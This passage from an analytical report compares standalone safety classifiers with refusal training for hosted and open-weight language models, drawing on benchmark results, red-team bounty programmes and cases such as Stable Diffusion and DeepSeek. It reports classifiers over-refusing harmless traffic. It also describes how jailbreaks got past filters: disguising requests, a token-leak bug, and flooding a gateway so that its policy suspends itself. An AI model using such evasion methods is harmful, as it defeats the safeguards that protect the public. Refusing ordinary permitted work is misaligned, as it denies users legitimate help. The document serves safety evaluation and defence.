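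Apple delayed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It did not cite the faults in NeuralHash as its reason. Privacy groups and security researchers had objected that once the system existed, a government could order Apple to search for other things, such as political images. Apple at first replied that it would refuse such orders and would use only fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations under at least two different governments. By August 2023 it agreed with the critics. It told the Heat Initiative, a campaign group, that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance" and would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit.

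Apple did release a different on-device classifier, which blurs nude images that children send or receive in its Messages app and warns them before they look. Apple doesn't learn what the classifier detects, and parents decide whether it stays on. It caused far less controversy, but it was not designed to catch an adult who wants to keep illegal images.

### How far the comparison with open-weight models holds

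An optional filter on a downloaded model would probably reach the same sort of people as IFTAS's scanner did. The firm with the homework helper would use it, like an administrator who signs up because abuse on the server would be a disaster. The person who wants a pipe bomb would not, just as someone running a server to host abuse would not sign up for the scanner. The Turkish case suggests that a filter shipped with the model and switched on by default would also cover many people who have no strong feelings about it, such as the person who summarises emails on a laptop. But anyone with a reason to switch the filter off could still do so, and a single person can cause some of the harms.

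The experience with NeuralHash also applies fairly directly to guard models, because an attacker can download one and test disguised requests against it in private. The developer can later publish a better guard model but, like Mastodon's developers, has to rely on other people to install it.

The good results from hash matching are much less relevant to language models. IFTAS had few false positives because it searched for copies of files that somebody had already identified. A language model generates new text each time, so its filter has to classify material that nobody has identified before.

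The biggest difference between platforms and open-weight models is that a post needs an audience. Blocking a Mastodon server reduces the harm it can do because its users lose readers, and WhatsApp learns about many scams from victims' complaints. A model's answer can stay on the computer that produced it and be read only by the person who asked for it. The closest equivalent on a platform is two WhatsApp users who willingly trade illegal images. WhatsApp handles this case worst, but those users still need accounts, which it can close.

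WhatsApp and Apple could also withhold a service from people who avoided their controls. A person using an altered version of WhatsApp risks losing access to everyone they talk to on it, and Apple could have made scanning a condition of using iCloud Photos. The developer of an open-weight model has no similar service to withhold, because the model works without the developer's help once someone has downloaded the weights. A filter on the user's own computer could avoid the privacy objections to Apple's plan by sending no reports, but then nobody else would know if the user deleted it.

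How much this matters depends on what the person does with the output. A fraudster who uses a downloaded model to write a thousand emails still has to send them, and the email provider can filter them as spam and close the account. Someone who asks for bomb-making instructions can read them without going through another service that could intervene.

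## How well do separate classifiers protect a hosted language model?

The operator of a hosted service runs both the filter and the main model, and users can't switch the filter off. These are probably the best conditions a filter will have, so results from hosted services indicate roughly the most a filter can do on downloaded weights.

Separate classifiers vary a great deal in how well they work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built classifiers for one narrow and dangerous subject, and in its tests they stopped far more attacks than refusal training did. Downloadable guard models meant to cover most kinds of harm do much worse, and have missed about 10% to 50% of harmful items in public tests.

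### Checking the question and the reply

Suppose a user asks how poisonous a common pesticide is. An input guard should let this harmless question through, but the reply could go beyond symptoms and first aid to explain how to make the poison. The input guard can't catch that because the harm isn't in the question. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) use a similar example in *HaloGuard 2.0* to explain why a service also needs an output guard.

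The simplest output guard checks a reply only once it is complete. Most chatbots show a reply while the model is still writing it, so a service using this guard would have to either hold back the whole text until it is checked or let the user read it first. A streaming guard scores the reply after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the reply when the scores get too high.

HaloGuard 2.0, a small classifier with downloadable weights from the company Astroware AI, scores each token of a reply for harm. It stops the reply if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. If the scores ran 0.10, 0.72, 0.40, 0.74, 0.81, the classifier would stop the reply at 0.81, because the 0.72 was followed by a score below 0.70. The higher limit lets it stop very short harmful answers, while the lower one catches replies that become harmful gradually.

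By the time the guard stops a reply, the user has seen the first part of the harmful text. Lenin and colleagues advise services that can't accept this to hold back a few words before showing them. Errors in the surrounding code can let more through. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that during a test of Anthropic's classifiers, a coding error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. One tester's apparently complete success depended on this error.

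A streaming guard can also get good scores while largely ignoring the reply. In most training data, harmful replies are harmful from the first word, so a guard can do well just by recognising harmful questions. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of their guard on 332 pairs of replies. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guard stopped only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%.

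More training on pairs like these helped the guard catch replies that turned harmful midway, but made it worse at other tasks. In one round of development, one version caught 72.6% of such replies but scored poorly on standard benchmarks. A blend of that version and the original guard scored better on the benchmarks but caught only 47.6%, and the released model is also a blend.

Every guard needs a threshold, and a stricter one misses less harmful content but flags more harmless content by mistake. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) within fixed limits on false positives. For one set of real conversations, the classifiers could block at most an extra 0.5% of harmless requests. The researchers had built an earlier prototype mainly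 to be hard to break, and it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

### Fixed categories and written policies

A guard also needs a definition of harm. Meta trained Llama Guard on examples labelled with a fixed list of risk categories. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard also uses categories, and adds a "controversial" label for content that some services would allow and others wouldn't. Google advertises ShieldGemma for four kinds of harm, but the model also accepts a short written guideline with each request.

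Classifiers with fixed categories work for an operator whose rules resemble the ones in the training data. They are less useful to a video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. The forum would have to either collect examples and train its own classifier, or write the rule down and give it to gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI classifier that takes a policy as part of its input.

That flexibility doesn't guarantee accuracy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the guard received several policies at once and had to classify a text under each of them. An answer counted as correct only if every label was correct, and the larger version got 46.3% right. With ten policies and independent errors, a guard that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would get the same score. OpenAI doesn't give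 the number of policies, so the score can't be converted into an error rate for a single policy.

The score is more useful for comparing models. OpenAI's much larger general model, gpt-5-thinking, scored 43.2% on the same test, and the ordinary gpt-oss-120b, from which OpenAI made the guard, scored 32.5%. Training for the task therefore helped a lot. OpenAI's unreleased internal guard scored 52.2%.

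A written policy can also guide the training of an ordinary classifier. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers trained from a "constitution", a list of what to allow, such as recipes for mustard, and what to block, such as recipes for mustard gas. A language model writes thousands of harmful and harmless examples for each rule, other programs translate and disguise them, and the classifier learns from the result. To cover a new danger, Anthropic edits the list, generates more examples and retrains the classifier, without waiting for people to collect and label real cases.

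*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes Astroware's input guard, applies the method to 46 broad policies with 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the training data include harmless requests on the same topic in much the same words, so the guard can't succeed just by spotting alarming words. Twitch's AutoMod seemed to rely on such words.

Guards built for a fixed task can be very small. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 0.3 billion parameters that processed text up to 16 times as fast as guards 23 to 90 times its size. Its average F1 on harmful prompts was 87.7, compared with 89.4 for the best of the larger guards. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

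### Error rates in public tests

The kinds of mistakes a guard makes matter as much as the number. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four downloadable guards and six general-purpose models on the same set of about 1,200 English items from six existing benchmarks. Roughly half the items were harmful.

| Model | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
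| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| Six general-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% |

ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items partly because its four categories exclude much of the content labeled harmful in the benchmarks. An operator concerned only with those four categories would probably see a lower miss rate. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because each was trained on data that overlapped with one of the benchmarks.

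The table's average makes most general-purpose models look worse than they are, because one of the six, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged more than 80% of harmless items. Without it, the average false-positive rate falls to about 23%, still higher than any guard's rate. These models can also be sensitive to small changes in their instructions. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", Gemma 2 9B's miss rate on one benchmark rose from 12% to 30%.

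Nearly all of these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the table is a poor guide to what a current model could do. Hu also tested the newer gpt-5.4-mini on a slightly wider set of items and found a false-positive rate of 9.7% and a miss rate of 19.4%, about the same range as the dedicated guards.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* covers more recent guards, including Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, but its three datasets also come from 2023 and 2024. The firm worked with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards it compared, but says it did the analysis independently. It gave each guard 7,232 prompts. Some guards caught more of the harmful prompts but also blocked more of the harmless ones, and the firm concluded that no guard was best for every use. It didn't test any replies, so its results don't show how well output guards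 work.

Replies seem to be harder to judge than prompts. The smaller version of HaloGuard 1.0, which checks prompts, has a false-positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5% across seven benchmarks. HaloGuard 2.0, which is the same size but checks replies, has a false-positive rate of 14.3% and a miss rate of 19.5% across 12,347 replies from six benchmarks. On WildGuardTest, which has labels for both prompts and replies, the prompt classifier had an F1 score of 95.9 and the reply classifier had 71.9.

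Lenin and colleagues compared their output guard with others by average F1 on the six benchmarks. HaloGuard 2.0 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard both scored 83.6. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 80.9, Llama Guard 4 scored 68.9, and the largest ShieldGemma scored 65.6.

HaloGuard's own score may be slightly inflated, because its developers used the guard's mistakes on these same benchmarks to decide what further training data to write. They excluded the test items, but the new data still trained the guard on the kinds of case it had got wrong. They also chose its thresholds on the benchmarks, though this made little difference. The score was 83.3 when they chose the thresholds on one half of the data and tested on the other.

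Benchmark labels are another source of error. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent mistakes by an intermediate version of their guard and judged that about two-thirds were real. They thought the benchmark label was wrong in 19.4% of cases and that the benchmark's policy differed from theirs in 18.1%, with some cases in both groups. Developers are not neutral judges of their own guard's mistakes, but Tonneau and colleagues' trained annotators also often disagreed about which tweets were hateful, so some benchmark labels are probably wrong.

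Average scores also depend on which benchmarks are included. Llama Guard 4's average F1 on prompts is 75.9 in the HaloGuard reports and 82.5 in Zaratiana and colleagues' study. Zaratiana and colleagues left out two of the seven benchmarks, which happen to be Llama Guard 4's two worst. The HaloGuard figures for the other five also average 82.5.

A guard's performance can vary by language as much as that of the platforms' classifiers. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 missed 4.6% of harmful replies in English and 22.2% in Hindi. The average across all 17 languages was 7.5%, but a service with many Hindi speakers would learn little from that figure.

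### Filters and refusals against the same attacks

None of these benchmarks shows whether a filter does better than refusal training, which requires testing both on the same attacks. Sharma and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They took a random tenth of the prompts that testers had written to break Anthropic's prototype, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and ran them on several versions of Claude. They counted an attack as successful if the reply had at least half as much relevant detail as a reply from a model with no safeguards.

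| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and an input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Most of the attacks failed even against the model with no safeguards. To get past the classifiers, the testers had often reworded their questions so heavily that the answers no longer contained what they wanted. Of the attacks that could work, refusal training stopped about one in eight, and the two classifiers stopped about 96% of the rest.

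The testers were trying to beat the classifiers, which should have made them look worse than they would against other attacks. But the prototype they tested refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so it could not have replaced refusal training in a real product. An improved version with a false-positive rate of about 1.74% let even fewer of the same attacks through, though no tester had tried to break it.

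The comparison doesn't test the classifiers on a model without refusal training, which would be the most useful result for our question. Sharma and colleagues seem to have added them to a model that already had it. Refusal training stopped attacks that made up about 2% of the total. Without it, the attack success rate would still be 0.5% if the classifiers stopped all of those attacks, and about 2.5% if they stopped none. Both figures are far below the 14% for refusal training alone.

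In a second comparison, Sharma and colleagues used computer-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons and a version of the classifiers with practical thresholds. They kept only prompts that worked on a model with no safeguards. With refusal training alone, 86% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the classifiers reduced this to 4.4%. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which could be chance. They also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

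The 86% figure overstates how badly refusal training does in general. The test included many of the attacks known to work best on current models, which became known because they beat refusals. It also included attacks designed to beat classifiers, but the researchers couldn't draw on years of public experience with those. The refusal training tested was also that of a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

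More recent refusal training can do much better against familiar jailbreaks. When OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests, gpt-oss-120b avoided giving an unsafe reply about 98% to 99% of the time, with no filter. Its results varied more on a harder set of long conversations that resemble real use, where it avoided unsafe replies in 96.7% of those about sexual content involving minors but only 69.2% of those about non-violent crime. These aren't the attacks that Anthropic used, so we can't tell from these numbers which safeguard is better. They do suggest that a filter would have to match refusals that are already good at stopping plain requests and well-known jailbreaks.

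### What happened when people tried to break the classifiers

Automated tests reuse known attacks. To find new ones, Anthropic paid people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every question on a subject. For some harms a single answer is enough, but making a chemical weapon involves many steps, and an untrained person would probably need help with most of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, which is about what the best tester managed, the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation but warn that it is only an illustration, since it assumes the steps are equally hard and independent.

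About 183 people took an active part in the first programme, which offered rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent around 4,700 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got the prototype to answer all ten questions in enough detail.

The version with practical thresholds was easier to break. Anthropic put it online for a week in February 2025 and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did. One of them had found a universal jailbreak, and another had come close. The most successful attacks generally disguised what the request or the reply was about.

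The demonstration was easier to beat than a real service in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, while somebody making a weapon would have to find out by trying it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have updated them and investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

Disguising a request has a drawback for the attacker, as code words did for people on social networks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), using a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% correctly, but this fell to 32% and 49% under two kinds of disguise that had got past the older classifiers. An attacker might find a third kind that reduces accuracy less.

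The older system checked the request and the reply separately, so it could miss a reply that looked harmless unless you knew the question. Cunningham and colleagues then built a classifier that checks them together. It was harder to beat but needed more computation, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it to pick out suspicious exchanges. In the final version they replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the numbers the main model produces internally as it writes.

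| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and reply | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

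Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final design and found only one serious weakness, which wasn't universal. A weakness counted as serious if a single attack got detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

The final design has the lowest rate of weaknesses, but the numbers are too small to show that it is the hardest to break. If it were as vulnerable as the previous design, we would expect testers to find only one or two weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the previous design, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A similar effort might succeed against the final one.

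The fall in computation is much clearer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run a large Claude model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. A probe adds very little because it uses results the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate guard model with only 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

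However, a probe is less separate than the other filters in this section, because it needs access to the main model's internal calculations and the developer has to train it for that particular model. Operators can't add one to a model they can reach only through another company's service. In earlier work on filters that reuse the main model's calculations, Anthropic cautioned that good results on a fixed set of attacks need to be confirmed by testing with people who adapt their attacks to the filter.

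A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, a tenth of the false-positive rate in the earlier example about rare dangerous requests. It is also far below the 14.3% for HaloGuard 2.0, mostly because the two filters have different tasks. Anthropic's filter looks for a few kinds of weapon in ordinary traffic, where nearly every request is about something else. HaloGuard covers dozens of subjects, and the benchmarks contain many harmless replies that closely resemble harmful ones. A filter that replaces refusal training altogether has to cover everything the refusals cover, so HaloGuard's task is more relevant here.

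Even a low overall rate of false positives can seriously inconvenience the people affected. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests its filters blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026, because too many of them were harmless. Its safeguards still blocked virology and toxicology work that could serve harmful as well as legitimate ends, so a toxicology student would still have had trouble.

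### What each layer adds

The published tests mostly add filters to models that already refuse, so we need another way to estimate how much protection a service would lose by dropping the refusals. Suppose refusal training misses 10% of harmful requests and a filter misses 5%. The table shows how many of 1,000 harmful requests would get through.

| Safeguards | If their failures are unrelated | If their failures coincide |
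|---|---:|---:|
| Refusal training only | 100 | 100 |
| Filter only | 50 | 50 |
| Both | 5 | 50 |

In an example with 1,000 requests, 100 get past the refusals and 50 get past the filter. If the failures are unrelated, the filter misses 5% of the 100 requests that get past the refusals, so five requests, or 0.5% of the total, get past both safeguards. If every request that gets past the filter also gets past the refusals, 50 requests, or 5%, get past both.

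In this example, dropping the filter raises the number of harmful requests that get through to 100, from five if the two safeguards fail independently and from 50 if their failures overlap completely. The effect of dropping the refusals depends on the overlap. If the failures are unrelated, the number rises from five to 50. If they overlap completely, it stays at 50, because the filter already catches every harmful request that the refusals stop.

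Real safeguards probably fall in between. If the filter missed a quarter of the requests that got past the refusals, instead of 5%, the two together would let through 25. Dropping the refusals would then double that number to 50.

Attackers look for disguises that get past every safeguard at once, which makes the safeguards more likely to fail together. Safeguards that work differently are less likely to do so. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that a probe and two separate classifiers gave to about 7,000 exchanges from attacks. The two classifiers tended to make the same mistakes. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with theirs, and combining it with a classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers. Refusal training, like the probe, works inside the main model, so it might also complement a separate classifier, but the study didn't test that.

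Refusal training stopped 14% of Sharma and colleagues' automated attacks, and 4.4% got past both safeguards. Classifiers alone would have missed at least that 4.4%, and could have missed as much as 18.4% if they also failed to catch everything that refusal training stopped. Removing refusal training could therefore let through anywhere from the same number of attacks to about four times as many. A test on a model without refusal training would measure the actual miss rate, and it wouldn't be hard to run.

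People can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.5%, it takes about 200 attempts to reach the same chance. The second layer therefore makes a persistent attacker easier for the operator to notice, if someone is monitoring the attempts.

### Which platform features a chat service has

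A company that hosts a model has most of the powers that let platforms respond to evasion. It can monitor users through their accounts and its server logs, and it can change the filter for everyone at once. Anthropic changed its filter in the summer of 2026, after a jailbreak for its newest models had led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked that technique "in over 99% of cases". The figure covers one known technique, and people who relied on it will presumably look for others.

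Above all, a chat service lacks human review before anyone sees the content, because its users expect an answer within seconds. Anthropic's system instead passes doubtful exchanges to a stronger classifier. In a month of real traffic, its first-stage probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to that classifier, far more than human reviewers could have read in time.

Hu's results suggest how much human reviewers might help. Gemma 2 9B, one of the general-purpose models, was wrong about 17.3% of all items, but only 8.4% of the half it was most confident about. A platform could let the software decide that half and send the rest to people. A chat service has no such reviewers, so the software must also decide the doubtful half, where it is wrong more often.

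People can still review conversations afterwards. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower guard in the background while the user is getting a reply, and intervenes if the guard finds a problem. After a later review, the company can close an account or retrain a classifier, both of which help against the next attempt.

A chat service also gets less help from user reports, because the only person who sees a harmful answer is usually the one who asked for it.

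Platforms can also limit the damage from their mistakes. If Facebook removes a post after an hour, it prevents any later views. An operator that discovers a harmful reply after an hour can delete it from the chat history, but the user has already had time to read and copy it.

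## What happens to the filter when someone else runs the model?

The main objection to relying on a separate classifier as a filter is that people who download an open-weight model can run it without one. The company behind a hosted chatbot runs a filter because it wants one, but a developer who releases a filter with open weights depends on each operator being willing to run it.

A filter only has an effect if it is running. A developer could try to build the filter into the main model so that nobody could use one without the other. But people could then try to train it out of the weights, as they do with refusals, and the developer could no longer change it separately.

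Whether the weights work without the filter depends on the release. For language models they usually do, because the filter is a separate download that runs only if someone writes code to connect it to the main model. Casper and colleagues call filters "very valuable to release alongside open-weight models" but trivial to disable. They leave filters out of their list of technical problems specific to open-weight models because filters are so easy to disable and because hosted models use them too.

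Those willing to run a filter range from a bank that would pay for one to a hobbyist who never changes the default settings. A filter that comes with the model, already switched on, could reach both, and one company tried this in 2022.

### Stable Diffusion's image filter

In August 2022 Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. The company's announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, describes a safety classifier, "included by default" in the software, that removed unsuitable images after the model had made them. According to the announcement, users could readily adjust the classifier's settings. Stability AI presented the filter as a way to remove pictures users might not want, and users who did want them had no reason to keep it.

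*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who downloaded the system could trivially disable the classifier. Stability AI's licence set rules for use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them on other people's computers. Some people had innocent reasons to avoid the filter. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), which aimed to make the model produce fewer inappropriate images, used other classifiers to label its results because the built-in one had a high false-positive rate.

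Within months, online communities had formed to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and they shared ways to get round the safeguards. DreamBooth, a technique released in September 2022, let users teach the model a particular person's appearance from three to five photographs. Child-exploitation reports to NCMEC involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Those reports cover every kind of generative AI, including chatbots that wrote grooming guides, so they don't show how much harm came from Stable Diffusion or from switching off its filter.

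OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is a more informative comparison. OpenAI released the image model four months earlier but kept it on its own servers, where the company filtered prompts and pictures and suspended suspicious users. Researchers got some explicit pictures past those filters, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people.

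The two models differed in their training data as well as in who controlled the filter. OpenAI had removed explicit images from DALL-E 2's training data, while Stable Diffusion had learned from a collection that contained many of them, including some child abuse material. DALL-E 2 would probably have been worse than Stable Diffusion at making such images even with its filters off.

*Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, from The Decoder, reports that Stability AI removed explicit images from the training data for its next major version, Stable Diffusion 2.0. That version came out in November 2022, barely three months after the first release (Meyer, 2022, *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*). The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, argued that an open model able to depict both children and explicit content could produce child abuse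 images, so one of the two had to be removed.

Some users called this censorship, and a group named Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for a model without restrictions. Mostaque replied that users could train explicit content back in, which he said was much easier than taking it out. The new safeguard could therefore also be undone, but that took a set of images and some further training, while disabling the old filter took a small change to the software.

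That extra work may matter. Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards can reduce harm by making misuse harder, even if determined people get past them. They found that a few open-weight models dominate the making of explicit AI videos. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 62% of search results for explicit video models on the sharing site Civitai and an archive of it, compared with 41% for other video models. If most people use whatever is easiest, a safeguard that takes an afternoon to remove will stop some of them. Stable Diffusion's filter was so easy to disable that it probably stopped very few people who wanted explicit images.

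### DeepSeek's hosted filter

DeepSeek measured what its filter adds to R1, its downloadable reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, describes a two-stage filter on the official service. Software first checks each user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and the reply to another DeepSeek model, V3, along with 11 written safety standards. V3 decides whether the reply breaks any of them, and the service can then withdraw the exchange.

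DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions on sensitive subjects, half in Chinese and half in English, and asked them with the filter on and off. It then combined questions from the set with 2,232 jailbreak templates. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Questions | Filter | Unsafe answers | Rejections |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Asked plainly | Off | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| Asked plainly | On | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| With a jailbreak | Off | 85.9% | 1.9% |
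| With a jailbreak | On | 4.3% | 87.3% |

The jailbreak results come close to testing a filter without refusal training, a test Anthropic's published experiments don't provide. R1 alone rejected only 1.9% of the jailbroken questions, so its refusals contributed almost nothing, and the filter still cut unsafe answers by 95%.

The test was fairly easy, though. DeepSeek attached the templates to the original questions, so the words that trigger the first stage were probably still there. An attacker who knew about the keyword list would have avoided them. The test also has no ordinary questions, such as ones about recipes or homework, so it can't provide a false-positive rate for normal use. With the filter on, the share of safe answers to plain questions fell from about 69% to 64%, so it did block some harmless replies.

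Anyone who runs a downloaded copy of R1 without a filter should expect results like those with the filter off. DeepSeek advises businesses that build services on R1 to add a similar system. It published the full instructions for V3, and V3's weights are public, so a business could copy much of the design. V3 has 671 billion parameters, though, which is too many to run on a laptop.

Other restrictions do come with the downloaded model. *DeepSeek-R1* discusses safety in general, but R1 also avoids political subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, or repeats the Chinese government's position on them, even when people run it on their own machines. *R1dacted* (2025) studied this behaviour using 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor. DeepSeek-V3 censored about 13% of them, so the behaviour varies between models from the same company.

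*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses R1 to show the difference between behaviour trained into the weights and behaviour enforced by an external filter. A person who downloads R1 and changes nothing keeps the trained behaviour but loses the filter, which favours refusal training for such users. The trained behaviour isn't permanent either, since independent groups have changed R1's political answers without training a new model from scratch.

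### How people set up their own servers

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on your own hardware. By default, it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but one setting opens it to the internet, and it has no built-in login. Researchers can therefore find many of the exposed servers and see which models they offer.

SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. At least 201 used a standard "uncensored" template, a set of written instructions for the model to drop its guardrails.

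That is only about 0.1% of the servers, but the researchers couldn't read every server's instructions. They could see them for roughly a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity (Reuters report carried by Carrier Management, 2026). The count would also miss anyone running a model that had already been trained not to refuse, since such a model needs no special instructions. The survey therefore shows that some operators deliberately remove safeguards, but it doesn't establish how many do.

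The evidence about careless operators is better. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year and found 152,137 addresses with an open Ollama server. They tracked servers running versions older than the fixes for five known security flaws. By the end of the study, only 0.43% to 2.90% had installed a fixed version at the same address, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. One of the flaws lets an attacker run programs on the server. A fix came out in 2024, but the share of servers running older versions rose from 7.9% to 9.3%.

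These figures probably make operators in general look worse than they are. A careful operator wouldn't leave a server open to the internet, and one who updated the software while moving to a new address would count as having disappeared. Still, many of these operators hadn't installed an update that protects their own machine, so they seem unlikely to keep installing new versions of a guard model that mainly protects others.

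Xu and colleagues also ranked the models on these servers, and none of the ten most common was a guard. The third most common was nomic-embed-text, a small helper model for searching documents, so operators do install a second model when they have a use for it. Guards may still be among the thousands of rarer models, and some operators may run a filter elsewhere, such as in the app that sends requests to the server.

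A filter in the app wouldn't protect an open server from strangers, who can skip the app and send requests directly to the model. Ollama's interface also lets them delete models and install others. The operator may mean no harm and may even want a filter, while somebody else uses the machine to write spam.

### A model without refusals, with a filter sold separately

At least one company already sells something close to a model that relies on a filter instead of refusal training. Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, advertises AI that "doesn't say no". Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reported in September 2026 that the company made its latest model by removing the refusals from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The company told Gizmodo that its models still won't produce text describing child sexual abuse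 or self-harm.

The company's own page, *Uncensored LLM API with developer-owned controls* (2026), describes its product as a model that refuses fewer requests, combined with rules the customer owns. Its intended customers include security firms, which need a model to write attack code to test their own defences. Mainstream models often refuse such requests. A separate filter would let such a firm allow attack code while still blocking harassment.

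The filter, Policy Gateway, sits between the customer's app and the model. According to its documentation, *Policy Gateway*, customers can list forbidden words and switch on general categories such as hate, sexual content and illicit activity. When a rule applies, the gateway can block the request, rewrite it, replace the reply with a short summary or send the case to a person. Customers can run a policy in log-only mode before enforcing it, as Meta does with new classifiers.

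Customers have to pay extra for the gateway. A customer who buys only the model gets neither the gateway nor the original refusals, so by default nothing is filtered except the few subjects that the company always blocks.

The gateway's design also has a possible weakness. A policy can suspend itself for a while if it blocks or escalates an unusually large share of requests, which protects a business from a badly written rule that suddenly blocks all its customers. But someone could send a burst of forbidden requests to trigger the suspension, and then send the one they wanted answered.

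There is very little evidence of how well the arrangement works. The documentation gives no recall rate, false-positive rate or number of paying customers for the gateway. Banning specific words is likely to cause the same errors as Twitch's AutoMod. A ban on "pipe bomb" would block a historian who used the term and miss someone who described the device without naming it. The service shows that a company can sell a filter as a substitute for refusals, but not that the filter prevents as much harm as refusals do.

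In Gizmodo's report, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it alarming that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. Much of the report's criticism would apply even if the gateway worked perfectly, because a customer who wants dangerous answers can choose not to buy the gateway.

### Which powers the operator gets

The developer of an open-weight model gives up, for downloaded copies, nearly all of the five powers that let platforms respond to evasion. Whoever runs the model gets many of these powers, but they're useful only if that person wants to stop the misuse.

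A guard model that anyone can download is not secret, but a business can restore some secrecy by training its own version or by not saying which guard it uses. Its customers then have to learn what the filter misses by trial and error, as they would on Facebook.

A business can also run every customer request through the filter, as long as customers can't reach the model directly. The developer can't require anyone to do this. People blocked by one company's filter can also download the same model and ask again, while someone whose post Facebook blocks has no similar way to reach Facebook's audience.

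The operator can log what its users ask, but the developer doesn't see those logs. Casper and colleagues point out that this makes it hard even to know how people are using an open-weight model. Splitting the logs among many businesses also makes each set less useful. If a new jailbreak appears once in a million requests, a service with 100 million requests a month would receive it about 100 times a month. A homework helper with 50,000 requests a month would probably go more than a year without receiving it.

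Some operators choose not to log conversations. In its launch note on Product Hunt, Abliteration says it doesn't store prompts or replies by default, only technical records such as error codes and the amount of text processed. This protects customers' privacy, but it also means the company can't search old conversations when it learns about a new kind of misuse.

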